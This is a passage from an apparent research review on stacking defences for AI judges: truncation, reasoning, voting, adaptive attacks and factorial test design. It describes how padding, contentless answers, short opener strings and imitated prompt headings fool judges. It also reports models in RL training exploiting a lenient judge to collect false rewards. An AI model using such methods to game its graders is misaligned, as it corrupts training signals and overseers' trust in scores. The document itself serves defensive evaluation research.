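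The current version presents this as a single case, in which the average subscore rises unevenly from about 3.0 to 8.0 as the padding grows. One case shows that the weakness exists but can't show how often the attack would succeed.

Attacks can evidently interact just as defences can, since the padding and the optimised content each achieved little alone. A length cap therefore looks promising, because if it removed all the padding, it would leave only the optimised content, which the service had already withstood.

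The team didn't test a cap, however, and one may not have been enough. In the earlier version, the attack worked on a larger model, PAI-Judge-Plus, only when the padding approached 2,000 letters, or 300 to 400 English words. The smaller model needed less padding. A cap tight enough to exclude that much padding would also cut many honest answers, and an attacker who knew the limit could run the search again with shorter text.

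It also isn't clear why the padding worked. The service may shorten long inputs itself, for example, and the padding might have pushed out some of the judge's instructions. This is speculation, but if it were true, the remedy would be to protect the instructions, and a cap on answer length would help only if it applied before the service shortened the input.

### What a cut costs honest answers

Soumik tested whether five judges recognise completeness. He took 25 thorough answers and cut a copy of each to about 40% of its length, ending at a sentence boundary. The judges preferred the complete version in 22 to 25 of the 25 pairs (88% to 100%).

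The judges were right, because the shorter version had lost real content. But an evaluator who cuts only one answer in a comparison has nearly decided the result. A length cap does this whenever only one answer exceeds the limit. With a limit of 300 words, a 280-word answer stays complete and a 700-word answer loses 57% of its text, about as much as in Soumik's test.

If both answers exceed the limit, the one that puts its main points first has an advantage, so a ranking of models would partly measure how they order their material. That may be tolerable on a leaderboard whose rules everybody knows. It is more troubling in training, because the reward does not depend on anything after the limit. It therefore does not encourage the model to keep that text correct, even though a user who receives the full answer will read it.

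A cap could still partly offset judges' preference for long answers. Cutting Soumik's expanded answers to 64 words, the average length of the originals, would remove their length advantage but probably overcorrect. The extra wording is spread throughout the expanded answers, so their first 64 words contain less substance than the 64-word originals. The cap would therefore penalise padding, which is fine if the writer was trying to fool the judge but unfair if the writer was only being thorough.

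The easiest way to reduce these problems is to announce the length limit in advance, so that honest writers can fit their answers to it. The evaluator can then reject overlong answers instead of cutting them, so the judge never grades a truncated answer. However, rejection heavily penalises good answers that run slightly over the limit.

### Telling the judge about the cut

Al Masoud and colleagues define a judge as a function of two inputs: the material to grade and an evaluation context that includes the instructions and criteria. Truncation changes only the material. If the instructions were written for complete answers, the judge may then penalise answers for flaws that truncation caused.

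Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, encountered this problem while correcting a different one. They used Llama3-70B to judge whether models had complied with harmful requests. Some models produced gibberish or merely echoed the start of a compliant reply, and the judge counted this as compliance. When they added 50 such outputs to 300 human-labelled responses from JailbreakBench, a safety benchmark, the judge got all 50 wrong.

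They therefore added a second judge to check whether each response was valid, meaning it had real content. But JailbreakBench cuts responses at 150 tokens, and the validity judge rejected some substantive responses because they were incomplete. Rewriting the judge's prompt to allow for truncation solved the problem.

| Validity check | Accuracy on all 350 | Harmful responses missed | Harmless responses counted as harmful | Empty or garbled outputs counted as harmful |
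|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 6 | 21 | 50 |
| Default prompt | 88.0% | 26 | 16 | 0 |
| Truncation-aware prompt | 92.3% | 6 | 21 | 0 |

The default prompt caught all 50 empty and garbled outputs, but it also made the system miss 20 more harmful responses. On the original 300 responses, accuracy fell from 91% to 86%. With the truncation-aware prompt, errors on those responses returned to their earlier level, and the check still caught all 50 empty and garbled outputs. An evaluator who looked only at overall accuracy would have seen a ten-point gain from the default prompt and might not have noticed the new errors.

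This is good evidence that the harm from truncation depends on the judge's instructions. But Antonelli and colleagues didn't run the two prompts on uncut versions of the same responses, so they didn't fully measure the interaction. The new wording might have helped a little with those too.

A judge that is lenient about missing endings could also be easier to fool, because a severely cut answer looks much like one with no content. With the truncation-aware prompt, the validity judge still rejected every bad output, including the echoed openings, which is encouraging. But it only had to check for real content. A grader that also has to decide whether an answer is correct might check less carefully.

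The software that shortens the answers could notify the judge of each one it cuts. A short answer with no content would then get no leniency, because it had not been cut. The notice would have to be in the judge's instructions, since an attacker could fake a notice inside the answer.

### Truncation with reasoning

Neither RobustJudge nor Soumik's nine strategies include a truncation defence, so we infer here how truncation combines with chain-of-thought judging or voting. The numbers below are illustrations.

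Truncation might make a judge's reasoning safer by removing distractions such as extra length. In Soumik's length test, reasoning pushed GPT-4o toward favouring longer answers. If a cap made the two answers equally long, this preference would have less influence on the verdict. Truncation and reasoning together could then protect against padding better than their separate effects suggest.

Against ordinary errors, the opposite seems likely, because a judge can't reason about text it doesn't see. Blagoev and colleagues' judge caught false equations much more often when it reasoned. But if each false equation is equally likely to appear anywhere in its solution, and the evaluator keeps only the first 40%, the judge can find the error in only 40% of the solutions. Whatever method it uses, it accepts the other 60% unless it objects to the missing ending.

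| | Direct verdict | With reasoning | Benefit of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete solutions (measured) | 19.4% | 1.5% | 17.9 points |
| First 40% only (calculated) | 67.8% | 60.6% | 7.2 points |

The benefit of reasoning shrinks by the same proportion as the visible errors. If the judge penalises missing endings, it will reject more of these wrong solutions, but it will also reject correct ones.

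The real result could be worse than the table suggests, because a judge that reasons about half a solution may finish it and give the candidate credit. This is also the suspected failure with contentless answers. A severe cut would turn a long, wrong solution into a plausible beginning for the judge to complete.

Reasoning may not catch the attacks that a cap misses. In the RobustJudge tests, seven attacks succeeded about 75% of the time against DeepSeek-R1, a model built to reason before answering, and 71% of the time against GPT-4o. The corrected score gain was also much larger for DeepSeek-R1, at 0.56 compared with 0.12. The two models differ in many other ways, and the correction has the weakness described above, but the comparison is no evidence that reasoning provides general protection.

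### Truncation with votes

Five votes on a shortened answer are all based on the same text. If the cut removed the sentence that showed the answer to be wrong, none of the votes can reflect that sentence.

Cutting an answer short can also move the judge's chance of error across 50%. If the cut removes an attack completely and leaves the judge with a 5% chance of error, a majority vote of five lowers that to about 0.1%.

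Cutting an honest answer short can make a judge that usually accepts it usually reject it. For example, a judge might wrongly reject a good answer 20% of the time when it is complete and 60% of the time when it is cut.

| | One verdict | Five votes |
|---|---|---|
| Complete answer | 20% | 5.8% |
| Cut answer | 60% | 68.3% |

Voting lowers the error rate by about 14 points when the answer is complete but raises it by about 8 points when the answer is cut short. If the separate effects of voting and cutting added up, using both would give an error rate of 46%, but the actual rate is 68%. This harm appears only in clean accuracy.

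The votes could become more independent if each were based on a different part of the answer. With three votes on three separate parts, a command in one part would affect only one vote and would usually lose. But a mistake in one part would also affect only one vote, and the other two could still approve the answer. Requiring all three to approve would fix that, but more good answers would be rejected, because a single mistaken objection would be enough.

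## Gains that shrink when the attacks change

Researchers usually test defences for judges by running the same prepared set of attacks against every defence, but a real attacker may know about the defence and adapt the attack to it. Researchers working on image classifiers encountered this problem years ago, and some of their most discouraging results concern combined defences.

### Weak defences combined for image classifiers

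An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. By 2017 researchers had proposed many defences, but none was strong. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) asked whether combining several weak defences could make a strong one. They distinguished a static adversary, who uses existing attacks without knowing about the defence, from an adaptive one.

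One of the three combinations tested, feature squeezing, has two parts that its designers chose to complement each other. One part reduces the number of colours, which removes small changes to many pixels, and the other smooths the image, which removes large changes to a few pixels. The system classifies the original and both altered versions, and flags the image if the results differ too much. In its designers' tests with static attacks, it correctly sorted 99.74% of images into attacked and clean.

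The specialist committee has one classifier that covers all the categories and others that each cover a subset, chosen by which categories attacks tend to confuse. If the classifiers disagree about an image, it is probably an attack. The last combination has three detectors that separate teams designed without planning to combine them. It flags an image if any detector does.

He et al. gave the attacker full knowledge of the classifier and the defence. For each data set, they drew 100 test images, discarded those the classifier already got wrong, and searched for a small alteration to each remaining image that would defeat the defence. They found one for every image when the defence was feature squeezing or the committee, and the search also defeated the three detectors together.

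When every attack succeeds against both one defence and two, the success rate can't show whether the second defence added anything. He et al. therefore compared how much distortion the attacks needed. They measured distortion as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Combination | Images | No defence | Strongest part alone | Combination |
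|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | Handwritten digits | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | Small photographs | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Specialist committee | Handwritten digits | 1.38 | – | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | Small photographs | 0.11 | – | 0.18 |

On the digits, fooling the full feature-squeezing defence took 23% more distortion than fooling colour reduction alone. The committee raised the required distortion by 81%, but its attacker had to produce a specific wrong category, chosen at random, which is harder than producing just any wrong one. On the photographs, the alterations were still too small to notice.

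On photographs, attacks on feature squeezing unexpectedly needed less distortion than attacks on colour reduction alone. An image that gets nearly the same wrong result in all three versions should almost always beat colour reduction by itself, so the smallest distortion that beats colour reduction can hardly be more than 0.60. The search against colour reduction probably missed such an attack. Even an adaptive test only shows how well a defence resists the best attack found so far.

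He and colleagues tuned attacks against each detector and tried them on the other two to see why the detectors added so little to one another. Two of the detectors are networks trained to recognise attacked images, and the third estimates how typical an image is. Attacks tuned against either trained detector fooled the third more than 90% of the time, but attacks tuned against the third fooled the trained ones only about 20% of the time. An attacker who tunes against the hardest part may therefore beat an easier part without targeting it.

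The remedy was for designers to test their own defences with adaptive attacks, and within three years nearly all of them did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences, chosen to cover different ideas. They defeated all thirteen, although almost all had passed their designers' own adaptive tests. For most of the defences, accuracy under attack fell to that of a baseline model.

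Designers commonly made the mistake of reusing an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defence without reworking it for the new one. The successful attacks were simpler than the ones the designers had tried. Often only one or two components of a complicated defence mattered, and an attack could concentrate on those. The number of layers in a stack is therefore a poor guide to its strength.

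Tramèr and colleagues also found that many defences combined with adversarial training, which means training the classifier on attacked images, were less robust than adversarial training alone. The designers had claimed that each pair beat either defence alone. The attack used in training didn't reliably find adversarial examples, so the classifier never learned to resist strong ones. Presumably the other defence had weakened that attack. A judge could have the same problem if its developers retrained it only on the attacks that a weak search got through a filter.

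These results don't carry over directly to judges. The image attackers could inspect the classifier's weights but had to leave the image looking almost the same. Someone attacking a judge usually can't see its weights but can often submit any text. When the judge supplies rewards for training, the model being trained also adapts to the judge.

### A judge retrained on empty openings

To train a judge to resist contentless answers, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 160,000 graded answers that an earlier team had used to train its own judge, plus the 20,000 first sentences mentioned earlier. Those sentences came from solutions by GPT-4o-mini and were all labelled as wrong. The earlier team's judge had the same base model and the same training data except for the first sentences, so comparing the two judges shows what effect those sentences had.

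| False positive rate on the ten contentless answers | Qwen2.5-7B | Trained on graded answers | Trained on graded answers and openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five question sets | 12.6% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| NaturalReasoning | 15.2% | 5.2% | 0.7% |
| Worst case | 31.0% | 11.5% | 2.9% |

The final result is impressive, but ordinary training on graded answers, together with a different prompt, had already removed 11.5 of the 12.5 points. Adding the openings removed most of the remaining point. Nearly all of that gain was on NaturalReasoning, because the earlier judge made almost no errors on the other four sets.

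The retrained judge did not become too strict either. It agreed with human markers at a kappa of 0.90, compared with 0.91 for the earlier judge and 0.80 for the untrained model.

Zhao and colleagues checked that none of the ten test answers appeared in the training data. But six of the ten are opening phrases, the kind of answer the judge had learned to reject. The other four, a blank and punctuation marks, don't resemble the training sentences. On NaturalReasoning, training on opening phrases cut the judge's acceptance of the blank from 11.5% to 0.1%, so the judge had learned something more general than a list of phrases.

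A harder test could have used the six new phrases from the earlier search for sentences with similar meanings, two for each of three known openers. GPT-4o accepted these phrases about 18% of the time on average, against 28% for the three originals. Small changes in wording made a large difference. GPT-4o accepted one variant of a one-word opener on 7.6% of GSM8K questions and another on 36.6%. The published results for the new phrases cover only GPT-4o, so they don't show whether the retrained judge resists them.

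### A much larger pool of attacks

In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) tested the retrained judge and nine others on hundreds of short strings. To find the strings, they gave a language model a question and the heading under which the solution should appear, then collected likely continuations. They kept 300 candidates at a length of one token and gradually fewer as the strings grew, down to five at seven tokens. They then replaced the whole answer with each candidate and recorded those that changed the judge's verdict from no to yes. Because a language model is fairly likely to write these strings, a model in training could produce them by chance.

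The rates below are averages over four question sets: AIME, MATH, GSM8K and Multi-subject RLVR. A question counts as a failure if any string in the attack set fools the judge on it.

| Judge | Ten contentless answers | Large pool of found strings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 85.5% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 61.2% | 97.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 94.6% |
| Omni-Judge | 0.1% | 86.3% |
| Judge trained on graded answers | 0.3% | 6.2% |
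| Judge trained on graded answers and openings | 0.0% | 5.8% |
| General-Verifier | 0.0% | 0.9% |

The large pool looks far more dangerous partly because it contains many more strings. On MATH, the single best-ranked string fooled Llama-3.3-70B on 32.7% of questions, the top ten on 61.5%, and all 936 on 99.85%. The ten hand-picked contentless answers fooled it on 68.0%, so the top ten found strings were no better.

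If each string fooled a judge on a random 1% of questions, at least one of ten strings would fool it on 9.6% of questions, and at least one of 936 would fool it on 99.99%. The 99.99% figure is relevant to an attacker who can keep trying on the same question, but it greatly overstates the risk from an attacker with one attempt.

Comparing the retrained judge with its predecessor is more informative than looking at its rise from zero to 5.8%. Retraining with the 20,000 openings removed about 98% of the earlier judge's remaining errors on the ten contentless answers, but only about 6% on the large pool. Someone who saw only the first result would greatly overestimate how much the openings help against other attacks.

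Measured in points, however, the gain was 0.3 with the ten answers and 0.4 with the pool, so it didn't shrink. Li and colleagues also left out NaturalReasoning, where the openings had helped most.

Some of the remaining acceptances may not be errors. About 4% of the strings in one pool contain one of the reference answers checked, usually a single digit, and it is reasonable for a judge to accept a string that contains the right digit. Li and colleagues excluded such matches from a later test but do not describe doing so for this one. The retrained judge accepted more on MATH and GSM8K, where short numerical answers are common, than on the other two sets, which fits this explanation.

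In the later test, they added the strings to the end of a wrong answer instead of replacing the answer with them. Neither the retrained judge nor its predecessor accepted any of these answers on 200 questions. Qwen3-30B's failure rate fell from 100% to 23%, while Omni-Judge, a judge trained for mathematics, still failed on 58.1%.

General-Verifier, which writes out its reasoning before its verdict, has the best score in the table, but other evidence contradicts that score. Zhao and colleagues found that it accepted a blank answer on 66.8% of MATH questions and one opener on 87.0% of AIME questions. Li and colleagues tested the same ten answers and recorded no failures on either set, so the two teams must have run the judge differently. Prompt format clearly affects its verdicts, since ten strings that imitated the layout of its own prompt fooled it on 32 of 100 MATH questions.

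When Li and colleagues used General-Verifier to supply rewards, training collapsed in all five runs. About half of the 8,000 answers in each run were false positives. The judge received cut-off solutions with no final answer, supplied one in its own reasoning, and approved it. This is direct evidence for the mechanism suspected earlier with contentless and truncated answers. Tests on the ten contentless answers and the large pool had not revealed this failure.

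### Hardened judges and fresh attacks

Li and colleagues then used their attack strings for defence, fine-tuning each judge on 10,000 examples. Half were correct answers, and half were wrong answers or attack strings. They drew the strings for some versions at random from the pool. For others, they sorted the strings into nine classes by form, such as imitated prompt headings or plain short phrases, and trained equally on each class.

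Each hardened judge was tested on strings it had seen in training, which were found with its own model family, and on strings found with other families. The search was later repeated with a different random seed, and 3,954 strings that the first search had missed were kept.

| Judge and training | Own family | Other families | New search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge, not hardened | 99.1% | 30.4% | – |
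| Omni-Judge, random strings | 0.0% | 32.3% | 31.0% |
| Omni-Judge, balanced classes | 0.2% | 10.0% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, not hardened | 99.4% | 98.3% | – |
| Qwen3-30B, random strings | 3.7% | 0.4% | 10.3% |

For Omni-Judge, training on random strings gave perfect protection against the strings in the training pool and none against the rest. On Multi-subject RLVR, it raised the failure rate with other families' strings from 34% to 72%. Almost all of those failures came from strings that imitate the heading of the reference answer, which were rare in the training pool. Balanced training reduced the rate there to 17%.

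Qwen3-30B generalised much better. Its failure rate of 10.3% on the new strings is well above 0.4%, but the new pool is several times larger than the earlier ones, so the judge may not be weaker against any particular string.

Li and colleagues also ran a modest adaptive test, searching for strings in the hardened judges' own likely output. None of 50 candidates fooled Omni-Judge and none of 807 fooled Qwen3-30B. Zero out of 50 is still compatible with a true success rate of almost 6%. The test is also weak by the standard of Tramèr and colleagues, because it repeats the search that had worked on the unhardened judges and doesn't look for a method suited to the hardened ones.

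### How a narrow set flatters a stack

If an evaluator adds a second defence to a good one and tests the stack on attacks that resemble the examples used to build the second, the stack will look much better than it is. Omni-Judge with random strings is an extreme case, since the same training removed every failure on one pool and none on another. Keeping the exact training strings out of the test isn't enough, because the defence will handle new strings of the same kind nearly as well. Pattern filters, such as the instruction filter tested by Maloyan and Namiot, also look better than they are when the test attacks contain the phrases that their rules match.

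A test limited to one attack family measures protection against that family only. When Li and colleagues removed every string with a special marker, a prompt heading or a verdict word, the failure rate on other families' strings fell from 30.4% to 1.4% for Omni-Judge, but only from 98.3% to 94.5% for Qwen3-30B. Adding a step that cleans such text out of answers would therefore look very effective for Omni-Judge. For Qwen3-30B, cleaning changed nothing in a direct test, because ordinary words also fool that judge. One everyday word of agreement, submitted as the whole answer, fooled it on 50% to 87% of questions, depending on the question set.

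The gain also depends on the mix of attack families. Suppose the second defence cuts the success rate of injected commands from 30% to 10% but does nothing about padding. A test with only commands shows a gain of 20 points. If a quarter of the attacks in real use are commands and the rest are padding, the overall gain is 5 points.

Tests should also include ordinary variation, even though no attacker is behind it, because a stack's advantage is worth little if it disappears when somebody rewrites the same answers in another style. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) examined judges that screen answers for harmful content and found that a change of style alone raised the share of harmful answers they missed by up to 24 percentage points. That is more than the three input filters together gained over the best single filter.

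Attacks tuned on the undefended judge create a different problem. They may depend on details that any change to the input or the prompt disturbs, and each added defence makes another change. Suppose a set of tuned attacks succeeds 60% of the time, and each of two defences breaks half of them by accident. If these effects are independent, the success rate is 30% with either defence and 15% with both, so adding the second defence appears to halve the risk. But if an attacker can retune to reach 50% against either defence alone and against both together, the second defence adds no protection.

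Choosing attacks by their results makes this worse when the judge's output is random. If each attack fools the undefended judge 60% of the time, and the experimenter keeps only those that worked on one trial, the kept attacks have a recorded success rate of 100%. That rate would fall to 60% on a second trial with no defence at all, so a useless defence would seem to lower it by 40 percentage points.

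The same mistake distorts estimates of interaction. Suppose the attack success rate is 60% without defences and 30% with either of two defences alone. If the defences are independent, the rate with both should be 15%, but an experimenter who enters 100% as the undefended rate would predict 9%. Independent defences would then seem to interfere with each other.

Finally, an evaluator may try many stacks and report the best one's result on the same attacks used to choose it. Six defences can form 57 stacks of two or more. Suppose each defence and each stack really lets through 20% of attacks, and the evaluator tests each on 200 attacks. If the sampling errors are independent, the lowest measured rate will average about 16.4% among the single defences and about 13.5% among the stacks. The best stack seems three points better than the best single defence only because there were more stacks to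 choose from. Testing everything on the same 200 attacks makes the errors correlated, which reduces this bias but doesn't usually remove it.

Something like this may have happened with Omni-Judge. Li and colleagues compared seven training recipes on the same strings from other families, with one training run each. A recipe with ten strings spread over the classes had a failure rate of 4.0% and still accepted every correct answer. With 50 strings, the failure rate was 99.9%. When results vary this much between recipes, a low rate for one could be partly luck. Li and colleagues do not report testing the ten-string recipe on the new search's strings.

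### When a fixed set is enough

Many attackers don't adapt, and a fixed attack set measures protection against them. The results can also carry over to some attackers who do adapt. Li and colleagues used Qwen3-30B as a judge to reward a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, while it trained on 500 MATH problems. They did ten runs with the hardened judge and ten with the original.

Five runs exceeded 200 false positives with the original judge and none did with the hardened judge, while the average fell from 655 to 42. On GSM8K, three runs exceeded 200 with the original judge and none did with the hardened one. Across both question sets, 88% of the original judge's false positives were empty answers. The hardening had targeted attack strings, yet it cut accepted empty answers from 11,594 to 74.

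This success must be weighed against the result for General-Verifier, which looked safe on the same kind of fixed test but failed in every training run. The small model was also a limited attacker. A larger, 7-billion-parameter model still exploited the original judge between 96 and 191 times per run, but Li and colleagues do not report training it against the hardened judge.

A fixed set of attacks gives a lower limit on what an adaptive attacker can achieve, because that attacker can always use the best attack in the set. A high success rate is therefore conclusive evidence of weakness, while a low one is weaker evidence of safety. The gain from stacking defences, however, can either shrink or grow when the attacks adapt. Suppose the best single defence lets through 30% of fixed attacks and the stack lets through 20%. If adaptive attacks raise these rates to 90% and 50%, the stack's gain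 grows from 10 points to 40. The results from image classifiers make a smaller gain more likely, but an evaluator can't assume it.

A fixed set of attacks is a suitable test of a defence when the people or models that wrote the answers can't adapt to it. This is the case when an evaluator regrades old answers, runs a private test once and returns no scores, or mainly worries about models that produce empty answers by accident. The test attacks should then resemble the answers the judge will receive, in roughly the same proportions.

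On a public leaderboard, by contrast, entrants can submit again after seeing their scores, and a model in training is scored and adjusted thousands of times. For these uses, the fixed set of attacks is a useful first check, but the evaluator also needs attacks tuned against the full stack of defences and, separately, against the best single defence in it.

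## An experiment that would separate the three effects

Truncation, chain-of-thought judging and voting can each be on or off, which gives eight combinations. None of the experiments described so far ran all eight on one judge. A factorial design would do this with existing methods, but it would require many inputs and a lot of care.

Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, came close to such a design for two defences. He tested an application built on a language model in four versions, which were undefended, with a filter for known attack phrases, with budget controls that limit the size and rate of requests, and with both. The last version also had two further controls, so if it had done better than expected, nobody could have told whether the filter and the budget controls had made each other more effective or the extra controls had caused the improvement.

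### Eight conditions and one set of inputs

The worked example uses the invented attack success rates below. In it, voting slightly helps the attacker when most attacks succeed and hinders the attacker when most fail.

| Condition | Judge calls per answer | Attack success (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1 | 60% |
| Truncation | 1 | 45% |
| Reasoning | 1 | 40% |
| Voting | 5 | 62% |
| Truncation and reasoning | 1 | 25% |
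| Truncation and voting | 5 | 44% |
| Reasoning and voting | 5 | 34% |
| All three | 5 | 16% |

The evaluator fixes the cut-off length, the prompts, the temperature and the number of votes in advance, then runs the same inputs through all eight conditions. The conditions should differ only in their defences, so they should all use the same temperature, and the direct and reasoning prompts should be identical except for the instruction to reason. If the judge receives a notice when an answer has been cut, that notice counts as part of truncation.

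Keeping every individual verdict reduces the number of calls the experiment needs. The answer is either complete or cut and the verdict is either direct or reasoned, so there are four conditions, and the evaluator runs each one five times per input. The majority gives the result with voting, and the five separate verdicts give the result without it. This takes 20 calls per input, instead of the 24 needed to collect the single verdicts separately, and the average of five verdicts is a steadier estimate of the single-verdict rate than one verdict would be. Other researchers can also use the stored verdicts to see how often the votes split, or what the result would have been with three votes.

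The calls for different conditions should be mixed in random order, because otherwise a provider updating its model halfway through could create a difference between conditions. Inputs must not affect one another either. Two of Maiorano's versions limited how many requests one sender could make per second, and in an early run they blocked 98% to 100% of attacks, largely because his test sent requests too fast. When he slowed the requests to stay below the limit, the version with only budget controls blocked none and the full stack blocked 10%.

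A short pilot should check that attacks succeed often enough to compare the defences. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) reports results for all eight combinations of three mechanisms that might contaminate a system, but doesn't estimate how the mechanisms interact. Contamination was 0% in all four combinations that lacked one particular mechanism, so those four provided no information about how the other two interact.

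Strong defences cause the same difficulty. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) put seven safeguards around two chat models and attacked them with requests for harmful content. On the model that refused more readily, none of 300 attempts got through all seven safeguards, so there was nothing to compare with a prediction. They suggest first doing two small runs without defences, one with attacks and one with harmless inputs.

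### The model and its coefficients

The usual model for eight such conditions is a logistic regression with every interaction included:

log-odds of success = *b*₀ + *b*₁*T* + *b*₂*C* + *b*₃*V* + *b*₁₂*TC* + *b*₁₃*TV* + *b*₂₃*CV* + *b*₁₂₃*TCV* + *u* + *w*

*T*, *C* and *V* stand for truncation, chain-of-thought judging and voting, and each is 1 when the defence is on and 0 when it is off. *u* and *w* adjust for the particular input and the attack family. Leaving those adjustments aside, *b*₀ is the log-odds that an attack succeeds against the undefended judge, and *b*₁, *b*₂ and *b*₃ are the changes in those log-odds when each defence is on by itself. The pairwise coefficient *b*₁₂ is the combined effect of truncation and chain-of-thought judging minus the sum of their separate effects. The three-way coefficient *b*₁₂₃ is the change in any pairwise interaction when the remaining defence is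 switched on.

With eight rates and eight coefficients, the model fits the invented table exactly. The last column makes the same comparisons directly in percentage points.

| Term | Coefficient | Multiplies the odds by | In points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | −0.61 | 0.55 | −15 |
| Reasoning | −0.81 | 0.44 | −20 |
| Voting | +0.08 | 1.09 | +2 |
| Truncation × reasoning | −0.09 | 0.92 | 0 |
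| Truncation × voting | −0.12 | 0.88 | −3 |
| Reasoning × voting | −0.34 | 0.71 | −8 |
| All three | −0.18 | 0.84 | 0 |

The coefficients that apply to a condition sum to its log-odds, which can be converted back to a percentage. For the full stack, *b*₀ is 0.41 and all eight coefficients sum to −1.66, which gives odds of 0.19 and a success rate of 16%. Without the four interaction terms, the sum is −0.93, which gives 28%. Adding the effects in percentage points gives 27%, and assuming independence gives 31%, so the full stack does better than expected on all three scales. Truncation and reasoning, however, are exactly additive in percentage points and slightly synergistic in log-odds.

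Most of the surplus comes from voting. Voting alone raises attack success by 2 points, but it lowers attack success by 6 points after reasoning and by 9 after truncation and reasoning. Because the effect of voting depends on the other defences, "main effect" is ambiguous. In the model above, it means the effect of voting with the other defences off, which is plus 2 points. Many textbooks and statistics programs instead average the effect over all settings of the other defences, which here gives minus 3.5 points. Both definitions are legitimate, so a paper has to state which one it uses.

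For larger stacks, Maiorano suggests fractional designs, which run only some of the combinations, but these are a poor choice for measuring interactions. For example, half of this design could consist of the three single defences and the full stack. Comparing the two conditions with truncation to the two without it would suggest that truncation removes 20.5 points on average, but in the full table it removes 16.5. The extra 4 points come from the interaction between reasoning and voting, and no analysis of those four conditions could separate that interaction from the effect of truncation.

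### Inputs and attack families

Some inputs are easier to attack than others under every condition. The term *u* accounts for this by giving each input its own shift in log-odds. It is called a random effect because the model treats the inputs as a sample from a larger population and estimates how much that population varies. *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* gives the example of equipment trials run over several days, where a random effect accounts for differences between days and lets the results apply to days that weren't tested.

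*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, applies models of this kind to AI benchmarks. The models also estimate how difficult each item is and how much each source of variation contributes. Inputs can differ greatly. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's main experiment, the choice of harmful request accounted for 69% of the variance in log-odds.

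Such differences between inputs complicate the conversion to percentage points. Suppose attacks succeed 90% of the time on half of the inputs and 10% on the other half, and a defence divides the odds by three on every input. The two rates fall to 75% and 3.6%, so the average falls from 50% to 39.3%, or by about 11 points. Applying the coefficient to an average input with a 50% success rate would give a drop of 25 points. The correct method is to calculate the probability of success for each input with the defence on and off, then average.

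Averaging over the same inputs can also make two defences appear to interact when they don't. If a second defence also divides the odds by three, and the two don't interact on any input, the average rate with both is 25.6%. The log-odds calculated from the average rates predict 29.5%, so the pair looks synergistic. An evaluator should therefore report the interaction from the model with input effects as well as the one from the eight average rates, and expect them to differ.

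A single shift is not enough for the family term *w*, because it makes a family easier or harder to stop by the same amount in every condition. Truncation can remove padding completely and do nothing about contentless answers, so the model should let the effect of each defence vary by family. With only five or six families, the estimate of that variation will be very rough, so separate results for each family are still necessary.

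Soumik's regression also has a random effect for each answer pair, but it treats the stack as a fifth strategy alongside its members and has no interaction terms.

### How many inputs an interaction needs

An attack success rate of 30% measured on 400 inputs has a standard error of 2.3 points. The difference between two such rates, measured on separate inputs, has a standard error of 3.2 points and a 95% margin of error of about 6.4 points. A two-way interaction combines four rates, so its margin is about 9 points. The three-way interaction combines all eight rates, so its margin is nearly 13 points.

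In the invented table, reasoning and voting have a large interaction of minus 8 points. With 400 separate inputs per condition, its margin of error would be 9.5 points, so the experiment could easily miss it. The full design measures the same interaction twice, once with complete answers and once with cut ones. Averaging the two reduces the margin to about 6.5 points, but this assumes that the average is worth knowing.

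Planning for a reliable result takes still more inputs. To detect an effect at the 5% level in 80% of experiments, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. For a two-way interaction of 5 points at rates near 30%, the number of inputs per condition is

2.8² × 4 × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 2,600.

Detecting a simple difference of 5 points between two conditions takes half as many inputs per condition. Interactions are often smaller than the effects they modify, and halving the effect size quadruples the number of inputs needed, so detecting an interaction of 2.5 points would take more than 10,000 inputs per condition.

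Showing that two defences don't interact is no easier. A non-significant result may only mean that the experiment was too small. To claim additivity, the evaluator should set a tolerance in advance, such as 5 percentage points either way, and show that the whole confidence interval for the interaction lies inside it. If the true interaction is zero, an evaluator using that tolerance and a 90% interval needs about 2,900 inputs per condition for an 80% chance of showing this.

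Using the same inputs in every condition lowers all of these numbers. An input that is easy to attack then raises all the rates together, and comparing the conditions removes most of that effect. If the results in any two conditions have a correlation *r*, the required number is multiplied by 1 − *r*. With a correlation of 0.6, about 1,050 inputs, each run in every condition, would be enough to detect the 5-point interaction.

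A correlation of that size is plausible for some combinations of defences. Across harmful requests, Alotaibi and Ahmed found correlations of 0.49 to 0.65 between the results for pairs of weaker safeguards. Pairs that included their strongest safeguard, which stopped nearly everything, had correlations of 0.11 or less. With a correlation of 0.1, the experiment would still need about 2,400 inputs. A pilot run can measure the correlation for the judge being tested.

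Soumik's study shows how much it helps to judge the same answer pairs in every condition. He reports that 400 pairs can then reveal a difference of 4 to 5 points with 80% power. With separate pairs for each condition, the smallest detectable difference would have been nearly 10 points. But his figure assumes that switching on the defence changes the judge's verdict between right and wrong on only 40 to 50 of the 400 pairs. In the comparisons he prints, the number ranges from 35 to 95, and for the four that involve the stack it is between 64 and 92. That raises the detectable difference for the stack to between 5.6 and 6.7 points. An interaction would have to be larger still to be detected, perhaps 8 or 9 points.

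The inputs also have to be independent, which 400 attacks on 40 questions are not. The formula for a committee's effective votes applies here too. If attacks on the same question have a correlation of 0.6, the ten attacks on each question count as about 1.6 independent attacks, and all 400 count as about 63. Comparisons between conditions lose less precision than this, because a question's difficulty affects both conditions. The evaluator can account for the remaining correlation by resampling whole questions instead of single attacks when calculating confidence intervals.

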